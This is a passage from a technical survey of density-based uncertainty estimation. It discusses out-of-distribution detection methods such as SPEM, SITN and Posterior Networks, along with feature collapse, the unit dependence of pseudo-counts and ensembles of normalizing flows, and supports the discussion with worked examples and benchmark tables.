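In the example where the unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian half as wide as the familiar one, the left side is −0.375 nats per dimension without noise and 0.125 with noise of $\sigma = 1$, slightly above the guaranteed 0.112. Kim and Yoon tested this on real images by adding noise only to the house numbers. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.5 of the 255 grey levels.

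That trial required knowing which images were unfamiliar. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a guess instead.

1. Pass all the training images through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting features.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the features of the test image and any stored features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to every pixel.
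4. Compute the flow's density for the noisy image and flag it if the density is low.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.8 gets noise of 0.08. Kim and Yoon tested ten pairs of datasets with ResFlow and compared SPEM with the raw density, the likelihood ratio, the complexity correction, two typicality tests and a mixture model fitted to several statistics. SPEM was the only flow-based method with a high AUROC on every pair. The table shows six of the pairs. In the "noise only" column, the flow received only the noise, with its strength set by $\lambda$, and not the image.

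| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Raw density | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

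The last two columns undermine the case for using a flow at all. Similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. When the flow receives only noise, it can do little more than convert the similarity into a density, and this worked about as well as SPEM. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that SPEM does not surpass similarity alone on these pairs. They argue that the flow helps when similarity is a weaker signal. To support this, they ran a test with randomly drawn similarities that separated the datasets with an AUROC of only 0.76. With a flow trained on house numbers, SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82. But the raw density of the same kind of flow had reached at least 0.995 on those pairs, so adding noise made the score much worse.

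SPEM assumes that the differences that matter are those an ImageNet classifier can detect. Shifted and rotated digits test this assumption. With ordinary digits as the familiar data, SPEM detected foggy digits almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.70 for shifted digits and 0.62 for rotated ones. Using similarity alone improved these two scores only marginally.

### Testing the base point

Most corrections reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood, as Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) note in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, instead maps an image to its base point and tests whether that point looks like Gaussian noise, without using the density. A small colour image gives 3,072 base values. If the flow is perfect and the image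 is familiar, these should behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so one image provides enough data for a statistical test.

SITN uses two tests. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, sorts the $D$ values and compares them with the normal cumulative distribution $\Phi$:

$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\left[\ln \Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\bigl(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\bigr)\right].$$

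The first test gives a large value if the distribution of values has the wrong mean, spread or shape. The second test looks for patterns across the image. It computes the power spectrum, which measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher if neighbouring values are related.

In 1,000 dimensions, the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ passes the typicality test but fails the Anderson–Darling test, since a thousand normal draws would never all equal 1. Sorting the values of a random sample in ascending order doesn't change its distance from the centre or its Anderson–Darling statistic, but the spectrum test detects the pattern.

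To combine the tests, SITN ranks each statistic against its values on held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as the image's score. If an image's statistics exceed 60% of the held-out values on one test and 99% on the other, it scores 0.99. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching to train one flow on each of three datasets. Their comparison included DoSE (2021), which estimates how common an image's density, base density and volume change are among the training data.

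| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Raw density | Typicality | Complexity | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
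| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN's figures are more impressive than SPEM's near-perfect ones because SITN needs no unfamiliar data, second model or pretrained classifier. They are still uneven, and 0.671 for photographs and faces is too low for most uses. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for the raw density. Its weakest results were 0.60 for changed contrast and 0.64 for fog.

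Bomatter and colleagues also describe the method's control of false alarms as strict, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. For the 5,000 held-out photographs they used, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the actual false-alarm rate stays below about 20% when the nominal rate is 5%. The measured rates were close to the nominal ones.

The deeper difficulty, which Le Lan and Dinh raised about distance in the base space, is that a perfect flow followed by a rotation is another perfect flow. The rotation could turn values in ascending order into ones that look random, and both tests would then accept them. SITN therefore depends on the trained network leaving visible traces of the image in the base point. In the paper's flows, house numbers often left checkerboard patterns, and plain backgrounds left plain patches. But familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds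 left the same patches, and SITN wrongly flagged some of them.

### Unfamiliar data or missing knowledge

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as examples accumulate near an input, but the corrected scores only partly reflect this. A likelihood ratio with a fixed background model does mark $x$ as less suspicious when a larger share of the training data lies near it. But density depends on the share of examples, not their number. A thousand images and a million images from one source have the same true density, so an ideal ratio would be identical for both, although a classifier trained on the million would have learned far more. SPEM uses only the most similar training image, so one close example lowers its uncertainty estimate as much as a thousand would.

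A typicality test, which flags images whose log probability is far from the average, can rate an image as more anomalous when it becomes more common in the training data. Suppose one image makes up 1% of the training data and 1,024 others share the rest equally. The common image's log probability is 3.3 bits from the average. If its share rises to 10%, the distance grows to 6.1 bits.

The benchmarks can't reveal such problems, because a detector can score well by picking up any difference between two datasets. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues (2024) that separated CIFAR-10 photographs from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its authors enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, because the detector had been relying on the blur.

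Datasets can also differ in ways that do not affect the prediction. SITN flagged photographs damaged by JPEG compression with an AUROC of 0.97, though compression seldom changes what a photograph shows. SPEM mostly missed rotated digits, though rotation can turn a 6 into a 9. None of these scores uses the labels, so they are better read as evidence about where an input came from than as measures of epistemic uncertainty about its label. Using a score to decide when a classifier should abstain requires a separate check that the classifier makes more mistakes on inputs with high scores.

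## Densities over a network's learned features

Posterior Networks account for the labels and the size of the training set, which densities over raw images ignore. They use a separate flow for each class to estimate densities over a classifier's learned features, then multiply each density by the number of training examples in that class. The product serves as a pseudo-count of the training examples at a given point. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann designed the method in *Posterior Network* (2020) to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one pass through one network, without training on unfamiliar examples.

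### From densities to pseudo-counts

The method extends a standard calculation for coins. Suppose every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. After 50 heads and one tail, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a list of probabilities. Its parameters here are (51, 2), each count plus one. In general, if the parameters are $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_C$ and their sum is $\alpha_0$, the mean probability of outcome $c$ is $m = \alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and the variance of that probability is $m(1-m)/(\alpha_0+1)$. More tosses raise $\alpha_0$, so the distribution narrows.

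A classifier rarely receives the same input twice, so it can't base its uncertainty on a count of the labels observed for each input. A Posterior Network instead uses a normalizing flow's estimate of the density at the input's learned features.

1. An encoder network maps the input $x$ to a short feature vector $z$, with six numbers by default.
2. A separate flow for each class $c$ computes the density $p(z \mid c)$.
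3. Multiplying by the number of training examples in the class, $N_c$, gives the pseudo-count $\beta_c = N_c\,p(z \mid c)$.
4. Adding a prior count of 1 gives the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_c = 1 + \beta_c$.
5. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$ measures the evidence behind the prediction.

The table works this out for three inputs, with two classes and 1,000 training examples in each.

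| Densities under the two classes | Dirichlet parameters | Predicted probability of class 1 | Standard deviation of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.001 | (51, 2) | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | (51, 51) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 and 0.000001 | about (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The last two inputs get the same class odds from very different evidence. The input with parameters (51, 51) is like a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. Both digits are common in that part of feature space, so the odds really are even. The input with parameters near (1, 1) is like a picture of a shoe, and its even odds come from the prior. If the training set grew tenfold and the densities stayed the same, the standard deviation would fall from 0.05 to 0.016 for the scrawl but hardly change for the shoe.

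Each density integrates to one, so the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to $N_c$ over the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Earlier models called Prior Networks output the Dirichlet parameters directly, with no such limit, so an unfamiliar input could receive any amount of evidence. Their designers had to train them on unfamiliar examples to keep that evidence low.

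The encoder and flows train together. For an example with label $y$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\log p_y] - \lambda H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)) = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. The first part averages the usual cross-entropy loss over the Dirichlet distribution. For an example of class 1, it is 0.04 at (51, 2), 0.70 at (51, 51) and 1.00 at (1, 1). If the label is class 2, the value at (51, 2) is 3.54. Training therefore builds up evidence where the labels agree. The entropy term favours spread-out distributions, but with the default $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ it has little weight.

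### What the 2020 experiments found

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on two tables of measurements. Each row of Sensorless Drive has 49 numbers describing the currents in an electric motor, and each row of Segment has 18 describing a small area of a photograph. They removed one or two classes from training and checked whether the method assigned those classes less evidence than the familiar ones. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is 100 for perfect separation. The AUC-PR for random guessing, unlike the AUROC, depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar test inputs, so AUC-PR values are comparable only within one test.

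| Model | Sensorless Drive: accuracy | Sensorless Drive: AUC-PR | Segment: accuracy | Segment: AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| Without flows | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| With ordinary cross-entropy loss | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 99.4 | 50.6 | 97.3 | 58.1 |
| Dropout | 89.3 | 40.6 | 95.3 | 43.1 |

Removing the flows lowered the score on Sensorless Drive from 88.7 to 31.2, but that version also failed as a classifier, so the drop overlaps with a loss of accuracy. Segment gives a fairer comparison because the version without flows was nearly as accurate there, and its AUC-PR was still 63 points lower. Replacing the Bayesian loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered scores far less on both datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from the normalized densities.

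The size of the lead over ensembles is mainly of historical interest, because the networks had only three small layers and the results varied a lot with the settings. A smaller flow raised the AUC-PR on Sensorless Drive from 88.7 to 98.0 but lowered accuracy by two points. Increasing the feature vector to 32 numbers made the results worse on both tables.

### One flow for classes, quantities and counts

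A Posterior Network needs a list of classes, and its cost grows with the length of the list. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, removed both restrictions by separating the prediction from the evidence. A linear layer reads the features and outputs a prediction $\chi$. A single flow reads the same features and outputs the evidence $n = N_H\,p(z)$, where $N_H$ is a total budget set by the designer. The model then averages its prediction with a default:

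$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}.$$

The formula works for any outcome distribution in the exponential family, which includes the most common ones. The contents of $\chi$ depend on the distribution. It holds the class probabilities for classes, the mean count for Poisson counts, and the means of $y$ and $y^2$ for Gaussian outcomes.

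For example, suppose a model predicts 200 bicycle rentals in the next hour, and the default is one rental with a prior evidence of 1. If the flow returns evidence of 99, the combined prediction is $(1 + 99 \times 200)/100 = 198$. If it returns 0.01, the prediction is $(1 + 0.01 \times 200)/1.01 = 3.0$. Users should not read this second result as a forecast, because the default is only a placeholder, so they need to look at the evidence as well as the prediction. For Gaussian outcomes, Charpentier and colleagues rescale the data to a variance of 1 and use a default with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, which makes the lack of knowledge easier to see.

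In tests on bicycle rentals with whole seasons held out, the model detected winter with an AUC-PR of 55.0 when it used Gaussian outcomes, compared with 42.5 for an ensemble. With Poisson outcomes, the two scored nearly the same, at 85.2 and 83.9. But the Poisson forecasts had a calibration error of 31.0, compared with 2.0 for the Gaussian forecasts. Hourly rentals probably vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, since its variance equals its mean, and a good estimate of how much data supports a prediction does not correct that mismatch.

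The ensemble did better on images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers, the AUC-PR was 77.8 for the Natural Posterior Network, 79.2 for the original Posterior Network and 82.5 for an ensemble of five. Combining five Natural Posterior Networks, weighted by their evidence, raised the score to 83.2. The single model was faster, taking 76 milliseconds to process 4,096 photographs, while the ensemble took 362.

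Charpentier and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the evidence falls to zero as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Their encoder uses ReLU units, which make it linear within each of finitely many regions. A point that moves outward along a straight line eventually stays in one region, so its features grow without limit and leave the flow's high-density area. The theorem covers photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255 given to a network trained on values from 0 to 1, a mistake that a simple range check would also catch. It does not apply to an image of a house number whose pixels are in the normal range.

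### Fitting the density after training

A density can also be added to a trained classifier. Charpentier and colleagues tried this with their first model by training the flows on a fixed encoder. Compared with training everything together, this lowered the AUC-PR from 88.7 to 71.8 on Sensorless Drive but raised it from 98.1 to 99.9 on Segment.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, by Mukhoti and colleagues, also fits a Gaussian to each class's features after the classifier is trained. The sum of these densities, weighted by class frequency, measures only epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the classifier's output measures aleatoric uncertainty, but only where the density is high. The method doesn't use the density to compute pseudo-counts, so a digit classifier still gives confident probabilities for an image of a shoe, and the low density is a warning to disregard them.

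Mukhoti and colleagues compared this with an ensemble of five networks and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy of one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density of one network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Output entropy of the ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
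| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The feature density matches the ensemble with about a fifth as much training. It also detects house numbers easily, unlike the flows fitted to pixels. It improves on the network's own output entropy by a smaller margin, two to three and a half points.

A density can also be fitted to features from layers before the last hidden layer. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, fitted densities at several depths of trained networks. They grouped the training images by the network's own prediction $\hat y$, reduced the features with principal component analysis, and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to each group. The sum of these group densities, weighted by group size, is the density $p(z)$, which they use for epistemic uncertainty. Bayes' rule gives $p(\hat y \mid z)$,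 and its entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

The table shows the AUROC at four depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10. STL-10 is another photograph dataset, and it shares most of its categories with CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
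| CIFAR-10 rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |

The likelihood paradox is as strong at layer 19 as in pixels and disappears only at the last layer tested. Learned features therefore help only when they are close enough to the network's output to describe what the image shows.

The last layer's lower score on STL-10 is not necessarily a fault. Postels and colleagues argue that whether an input is OOD does not depend on the classifier, but epistemic uncertainty should depend on how well the classifier generalizes to that input. A network that correctly classifies a ship in an STL-10 photograph should therefore have low epistemic uncertainty about it. To test this, they rotated digits in steps of 20 degrees and tracked accuracy and uncertainty. Densities from deep layers changed much like the uncertainties of ensembles and dropout, while densities from shallow layers responded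 to smaller changes in the input.

### When a flow beats a Gaussian

Mukhoti and colleagues chose Gaussians because they need only a mean and a covariance for each class, though they acknowledge that a flow might fit better. Gaussians also tend to suit the features of a trained classifier, because late in training the features of each class often bunch closely around their mean, an effect called neural collapse. If each class forms a single compact cluster, a flow can improve little on a Gaussian. According to *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers first saw neural collapse in the last hidden layer and later in earlier ones too.

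A single Gaussian fits poorly when a class has several clusters. Suppose one feature of handwritten sevens is near −3 for sevens without a crossbar and near 3 for sevens with one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. A Gaussian fitted to all of them has a density of 0.13 at 0, where there are no sevens, and 0.08 at the centre of each cluster, where the true density is 0.40. With 1,000 sevens, an input at 0 would get a pseudo-count of 131, while a seven at the centre of a cluster would get 81. A flow could avoid most of this error, but so could a mixture of two Gaussians.

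Charpentier and colleagues made the clearest comparison by replacing the flows in their Posterior Network with Gaussian mixtures. On Sensorless Drive, the AUC-PR was between 61 and 72 for mixtures of various sizes and between 86 and 98 for flows. On Segment the ranges overlapped, at 91 to 98 for mixtures and 90 to 99 for flows. The mixtures were also less stable in training, and with two components, accuracy fell to about 60% on both datasets. This instability favours flows when the encoder and the density train together, but it is weak evidence about Gaussians fitted afterwards, because their parameters are computed directly from averages.

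Gaussians are hard to fit with many features and few examples. With 640 features and 500 examples in a class, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the density is undefined without a simpler matrix or fewer features. A flow can still return a number in this case, but 500 examples are also too few to determine a flow in 640 dimensions.

The case for flows is strongest in regression, where there are no classes to model with separate Gaussians. Postels and colleagues therefore used a conditional flow to model the features given the predicted value, and integrated over all values to get the total density. On a simple curve with a gap in the training data, the uncertainty from this density rose in the gap, as it did for an ensemble and for a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model for curves). For a well-trained classifier, it makes sense to start with Gaussians and use a flow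 only if it improves the results enough to justify the extra complexity.

### Features that collapse

Every method in this family depends on the encoder mapping familiar and unfamiliar inputs to different features. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the first one alone determines the class. In training, the second coordinate is always between −1 and 1. An encoder that outputs only the first coordinate can classify perfectly, but it maps (2, 0) and (2, 100) to the same feature. The flow therefore gives both points the same density, however good it is. Mapping different inputs to the same or nearly the same features is called feature collapse.

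Collapse also weakens the case for densities in Young's two-type example. Training only on type A does not require an encoder to record the type, so a density over its features might miss a type B input that a density over the inputs would flag.

A network can be accurate even when its features collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this with networks that perform equally well on two crescent-shaped classes but differ in how far their features collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues found the same weakness on images. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 with an added constraint.

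The constraint aims to keep distances between features in line with distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x_1, x_2) \le d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \le K_U\,d(x_1, x_2).$$

The lower limit prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper limit prevents tiny input changes from moving the features far. A function with both limits is called bi-Lipschitz. Residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, partly provide these limits in networks such as ResNet. Spectral normalization helps by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch any vector. If the added part multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the full block multiplies them by between 0.5 and 1.5.

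These limits are loose for a whole network. After ten such blocks, the distance between two inputs is guaranteed only to stay between about 0.001 and 58 times its original value. Most classifiers also reduce the number of dimensions, for example from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. Any continuous map that does this merges some inputs, so the constraint can only make harmful merging less likely.

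The constraint still seems to help in practice. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) tested models with a Gaussian process output layer on the two crescents. The model was confident even far from the data when it used an ordinary encoder, but its uncertainty was close to ideal with residual connections and spectral normalization. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirms that the constraint reduces collapse but attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* warns that a very small upper limit squeezes all the data together, so a tighter limit is not always better.

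The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks a method that combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output layer among the strongest single-model methods. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* presents a method for classifiers that are already trained. It uses measures of neural collapse to assess the features, which avoids retraining the network with a constraint.

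Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its input from its features, which should stop it from discarding information. Postels and colleagues found that this improved OOD detection without a noticeable loss of accuracy. However, different weights on the reconstruction loss gave nearly the same accuracy on mildly altered images but very different uncertainties, so accuracy could not be used to choose the weight. In the 2023 comparison, some features collapsed completely even with reconstruction.

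Charpentier and colleagues accept some collapse and define unfamiliarity relative to the task. They expect a network that classifies objects by shape to miss a change of colour, and they consider this reasonable, which it is if colour has no bearing on the label. Losing information is less reasonable when it would have shown that none of the labels apply, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an airplane.

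Learned features can also keep irrelevant information, such as instrument faults. In *Learning What's Real*, Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) fitted flows to learned features of about 100,000 galaxy images and examined the twelve images with the lowest density. When the features came from a general astronomy model, many of the twelve showed instrument faults, such as saturated pixels and coloured bands. The researchers then trained an encoder on pairs of images of the same galaxy from two telescopes, so that its features described the galaxy instead of the instrument. With these features, the twelve lowest-density images included merging and disturbed galaxies. The researchers judged only a few images by eye, but the result shows that a flow assigns low density to whatever is rare in the features it is given, so the encoder's designer has to decide which features matter.

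### Pseudo-counts depend on units

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so multiplying it by $N_c$ gives a number of examples per unit of volume rather than a unitless count. The result is roughly the number of class examples expected in a region of volume 1 around the point. That volume is arbitrary, and the region's size relative to the data depends on the scale of the features.

Stretching both dimensions of a two-dimensional feature space by a factor of ten multiplies every area by 100. This divides every density by 100, so a pseudo-count of 50 becomes 0.5. In six dimensions, the same stretch would reduce it to 0.00005. The stretch doesn't change the information about the input, but in the two-dimensional example it would change the Dirichlet parameters from (51, 2) to (1.5, 1.01) and lower the predicted probability of class 1 from 0.96 to 0.60.

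Stretching all features equally doesn't change how inputs rank by evidence, so OOD benchmarks can't detect the problem. The problem matters when someone reads the pseudo-count as a number of examples or relies on the predicted probabilities. Stretching only some parts of the feature space can change the ranking too, as it can for any density.

Adding dimensions has a similar effect. The peak density of a standard Gaussian is 0.16 in two dimensions, 0.004 in six and 0.0000004 in sixteen. With 1,000 examples, the highest possible pseudo-counts would be 159, 4 and 0.0004. This probably explains why the budget $N_H$ worked better when it grew with the number of features, as Charpentier and colleagues found in 2021. Their practical adjustment makes the evidence even harder to read as a count of real examples.

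The scale of the learned features is arguably not arbitrary after training, because the encoder and flows train on a loss that depends on the pseudo-counts, which favours scales that give good predictions. The original Posterior Network also passes the features through batch normalization, which rescales each one to a standard spread. When the flows trained on a fixed encoder without this step, accuracy on Sensorless Drive fell to 15%, probably because most features lay where the flows had almost no density.

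But a standard overall spread doesn't determine the spread within each class. Suppose a single feature places one class around −1 and another around 1, with 1,000 examples each. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.1, the pseudo-count at a class's centre is about 4,000. If it is 0.01, the pseudo-count rises to about 40,000, while the overall spread stays close to 1. Both pseudo-counts exceed the 1,000 examples in the class. An encoder that packs its classes more tightly therefore produces more evidence from the same data.

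### What labels cannot determine

Minimising the loss doesn't reliably produce the right amount of evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine networks trained to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, such as the Dirichlet distribution of a Posterior Network. Labels are enough to learn the class probabilities, because each label is a random draw from them. Learning a second-order distribution the same way would require draws of different class probabilities for the same input, which can't exist because the true probabilities for an input are fixed.

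Averaging an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution favours false certainty. Suppose a coin lands heads twice and tails twice. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives the Dirichlet parameters (3, 3). The average cross-entropy is 1.000 at (1, 1), 0.783 at (3, 3) and 0.698 at (51, 51), and it keeps falling towards 0.693 as the parameters grow. Minimizing this loss therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty that the coin is fair, after only four tosses. Four million tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails would give the same average losses, so the model would be pushed towards the same certainty in both cases.

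A prior prevents this. Bengs and colleagues note that a penalty for moving away from the prior can make the Bayesian posterior the best solution, and the entropy term in the Posterior Network's loss is such a penalty. However, certainty then depends on the penalty's weight $\lambda$. For a fair coin with one entropy term per toss, the loss is lowest when each side's parameter is $1 + 1/(2\lambda)$, which corresponds to $1/\lambda$ tosses in total. At the default weight of $10^{-5}$, that is 100,000 tosses, however many took place. The correct weight would be one divided by the number of tosses, but in a classifier the number of relevant examples differs between inputs, so no single weight is right for all of them.

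The critique is less damaging for Posterior Networks than for networks that output Dirichlet parameters without a density, because the evidence in a Posterior Network doesn't come from the loss alone. The 2020 experiments support this: replacing the Bayesian loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced OOD detection only slightly. The flow spreads a fixed total of evidence over the feature space, so it can't assign 100,000 pseudo-observations everywhere. But the encoder can still raise the evidence at the training points by packing them together, and training on the loss favours this until the pseudo-counts approach 100,000.

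Changing the loss is unlikely to solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss for second-order distributions seems to make an honest report of uncertainty the unique best answer, the way cross-entropy does for ordinary probabilities. If so, learning epistemic uncertainty always requires a prior, which affects the result.

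One can still test whether the amount of evidence is sensible. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proposes comparing a second-order prediction with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions that ordinary training would produce over repeated samples of training data. This reference depends on the type of network, the loss and the optimizer, so it isn't the true epistemic uncertainty either. But it does provide a check on the pseudo-count. A pseudo-count of 50, for example, is too high if predictions for an input vary across networks retrained on fresh samples far more than 50 real observations would allow.

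## Uncertainty about the density itself

A low density estimate suggests that an input is rare, but the estimate can be based on a lot of data or very little. Suppose one histogram is built from 100 training points and another from 1,000,000, and in both, 1% of the points fall in a certain bin of width 1. Both give a density of 0.01. With 100 points, the standard error is also about 0.01, so the true density could easily be 0.03 or close to zero. With 1,000,000 points, the standard error is about 0.0001. A single trained flow returns only a density estimate, without a standard error.

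Most methods for estimating this missing error compare several versions of the flow. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the density that one training run gives to $x$ and $p(x)$ the true density. Averaged over many training runs, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_\theta(x) - p(x))^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}[p_\theta(x)] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[p_\theta(x)] - p(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The variance measures how much the runs differ. The last term is the error they share, which comparing the runs cannot reveal.

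### Ensembles of conditional flows

In *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, Berry and Meger (2023) built ensembles of conditional flows for regression. Training five flows separately takes a lot of memory and computation, so they used fixed dropout masks to create five members that share much of one network. Each member has its own set of switched-off units, which stays the same throughout training and prediction, and trains on its own random resample of the data.

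As with class labels, the score is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. The entropy of a continuous outcome depends on its units, and switching from metres to millimetres adds $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats. This adds the same amount to the total entropy and the members' average entropy, so their difference, the mutual information, does not change. Berry and Meger prove that mutual information is unchanged by any smooth invertible change of coordinates, because it depends only on the ratio of each member's density to the average density, in which the Jacobian determinants cancel. Mutual information therefore avoids the coordinate dependence that makes rankings by density unreliable.

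This property also saves computation. In one version of the method, each member has its own spline transformation, and both entropies have to be estimated from samples, 5,000 per input in the experiments. In the other version, all members share one transformation, and each has its own Gaussian base distribution, with a mean and covariance that depend on $x$. The mutual information is then the same whether one computes it from outcomes or from base points. The entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_w$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma_w)$, so only the entropy of the mixture needs samples, and 1,000 are enough. (The paper prints this formula without the $e$. Used that way, it would add the same constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged.)

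Suppose two members have Gaussian base distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each has an entropy of 1.42 nats and their mixture has 1.76, so the mutual information is 0.34 nats. If the shared transformation multiplies values by ten, the entropies become 3.72 and 4.06, and the difference is still 0.34. The drawback of the shortcut is that the members can't differ in the shared transformation, even if it is wrong.

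Berry and Meger tested the ensembles on active learning, in which a model chooses its own training data. Each model started with 100 or 200 examples. In every round it scored 1,000 new inputs and added the ten with the highest epistemic uncertainty to its training set. The table shows the KL divergence between the true outcome distribution and the model's after 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs, where lower is better. The single flow chose inputs by total entropy, because with only one model there is no disagreement between members to measure.

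| Task | Gaussian process | Ensemble of Gaussian networks | Dropout | Single flow | Flows with separate transformations | Flows with separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with varying noise | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Curve with two branches | 2.30 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Canoe near a waterfall | 7.71 | 7.55 | 7.97 | 8.06 | 6.73 | 5.93 |
| Pendulum | 24.67 | 26.04 | 29.00 | 23.90 | 23.09 | 21.93 |
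| Hopping robot | 112.27 | 118.40 | 125.21 | 119.97 | 107.74 | 108.71 |

The flow ensembles had the lowest divergence on every task, but these results don't isolate the value of their epistemic uncertainty. The Gaussian process, the Gaussian networks and dropout all fit Gaussian noise, so they would have fit two branches poorly whatever data were chosen. Berry and Meger ran a better test on the curve with two branches, keeping the flow ensemble fixed and changing only the rule for choosing inputs. Mutual information worked best, while total and aleatoric uncertainty did worse than choosing at random because they kept selecting inputs from the same noisy region. The ranking of the models also depends on the metric. On the hopping robot, the Gaussian process had a slightly higher held-out log-likelihood than either flow ensemble.

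### Disagreement between velocities

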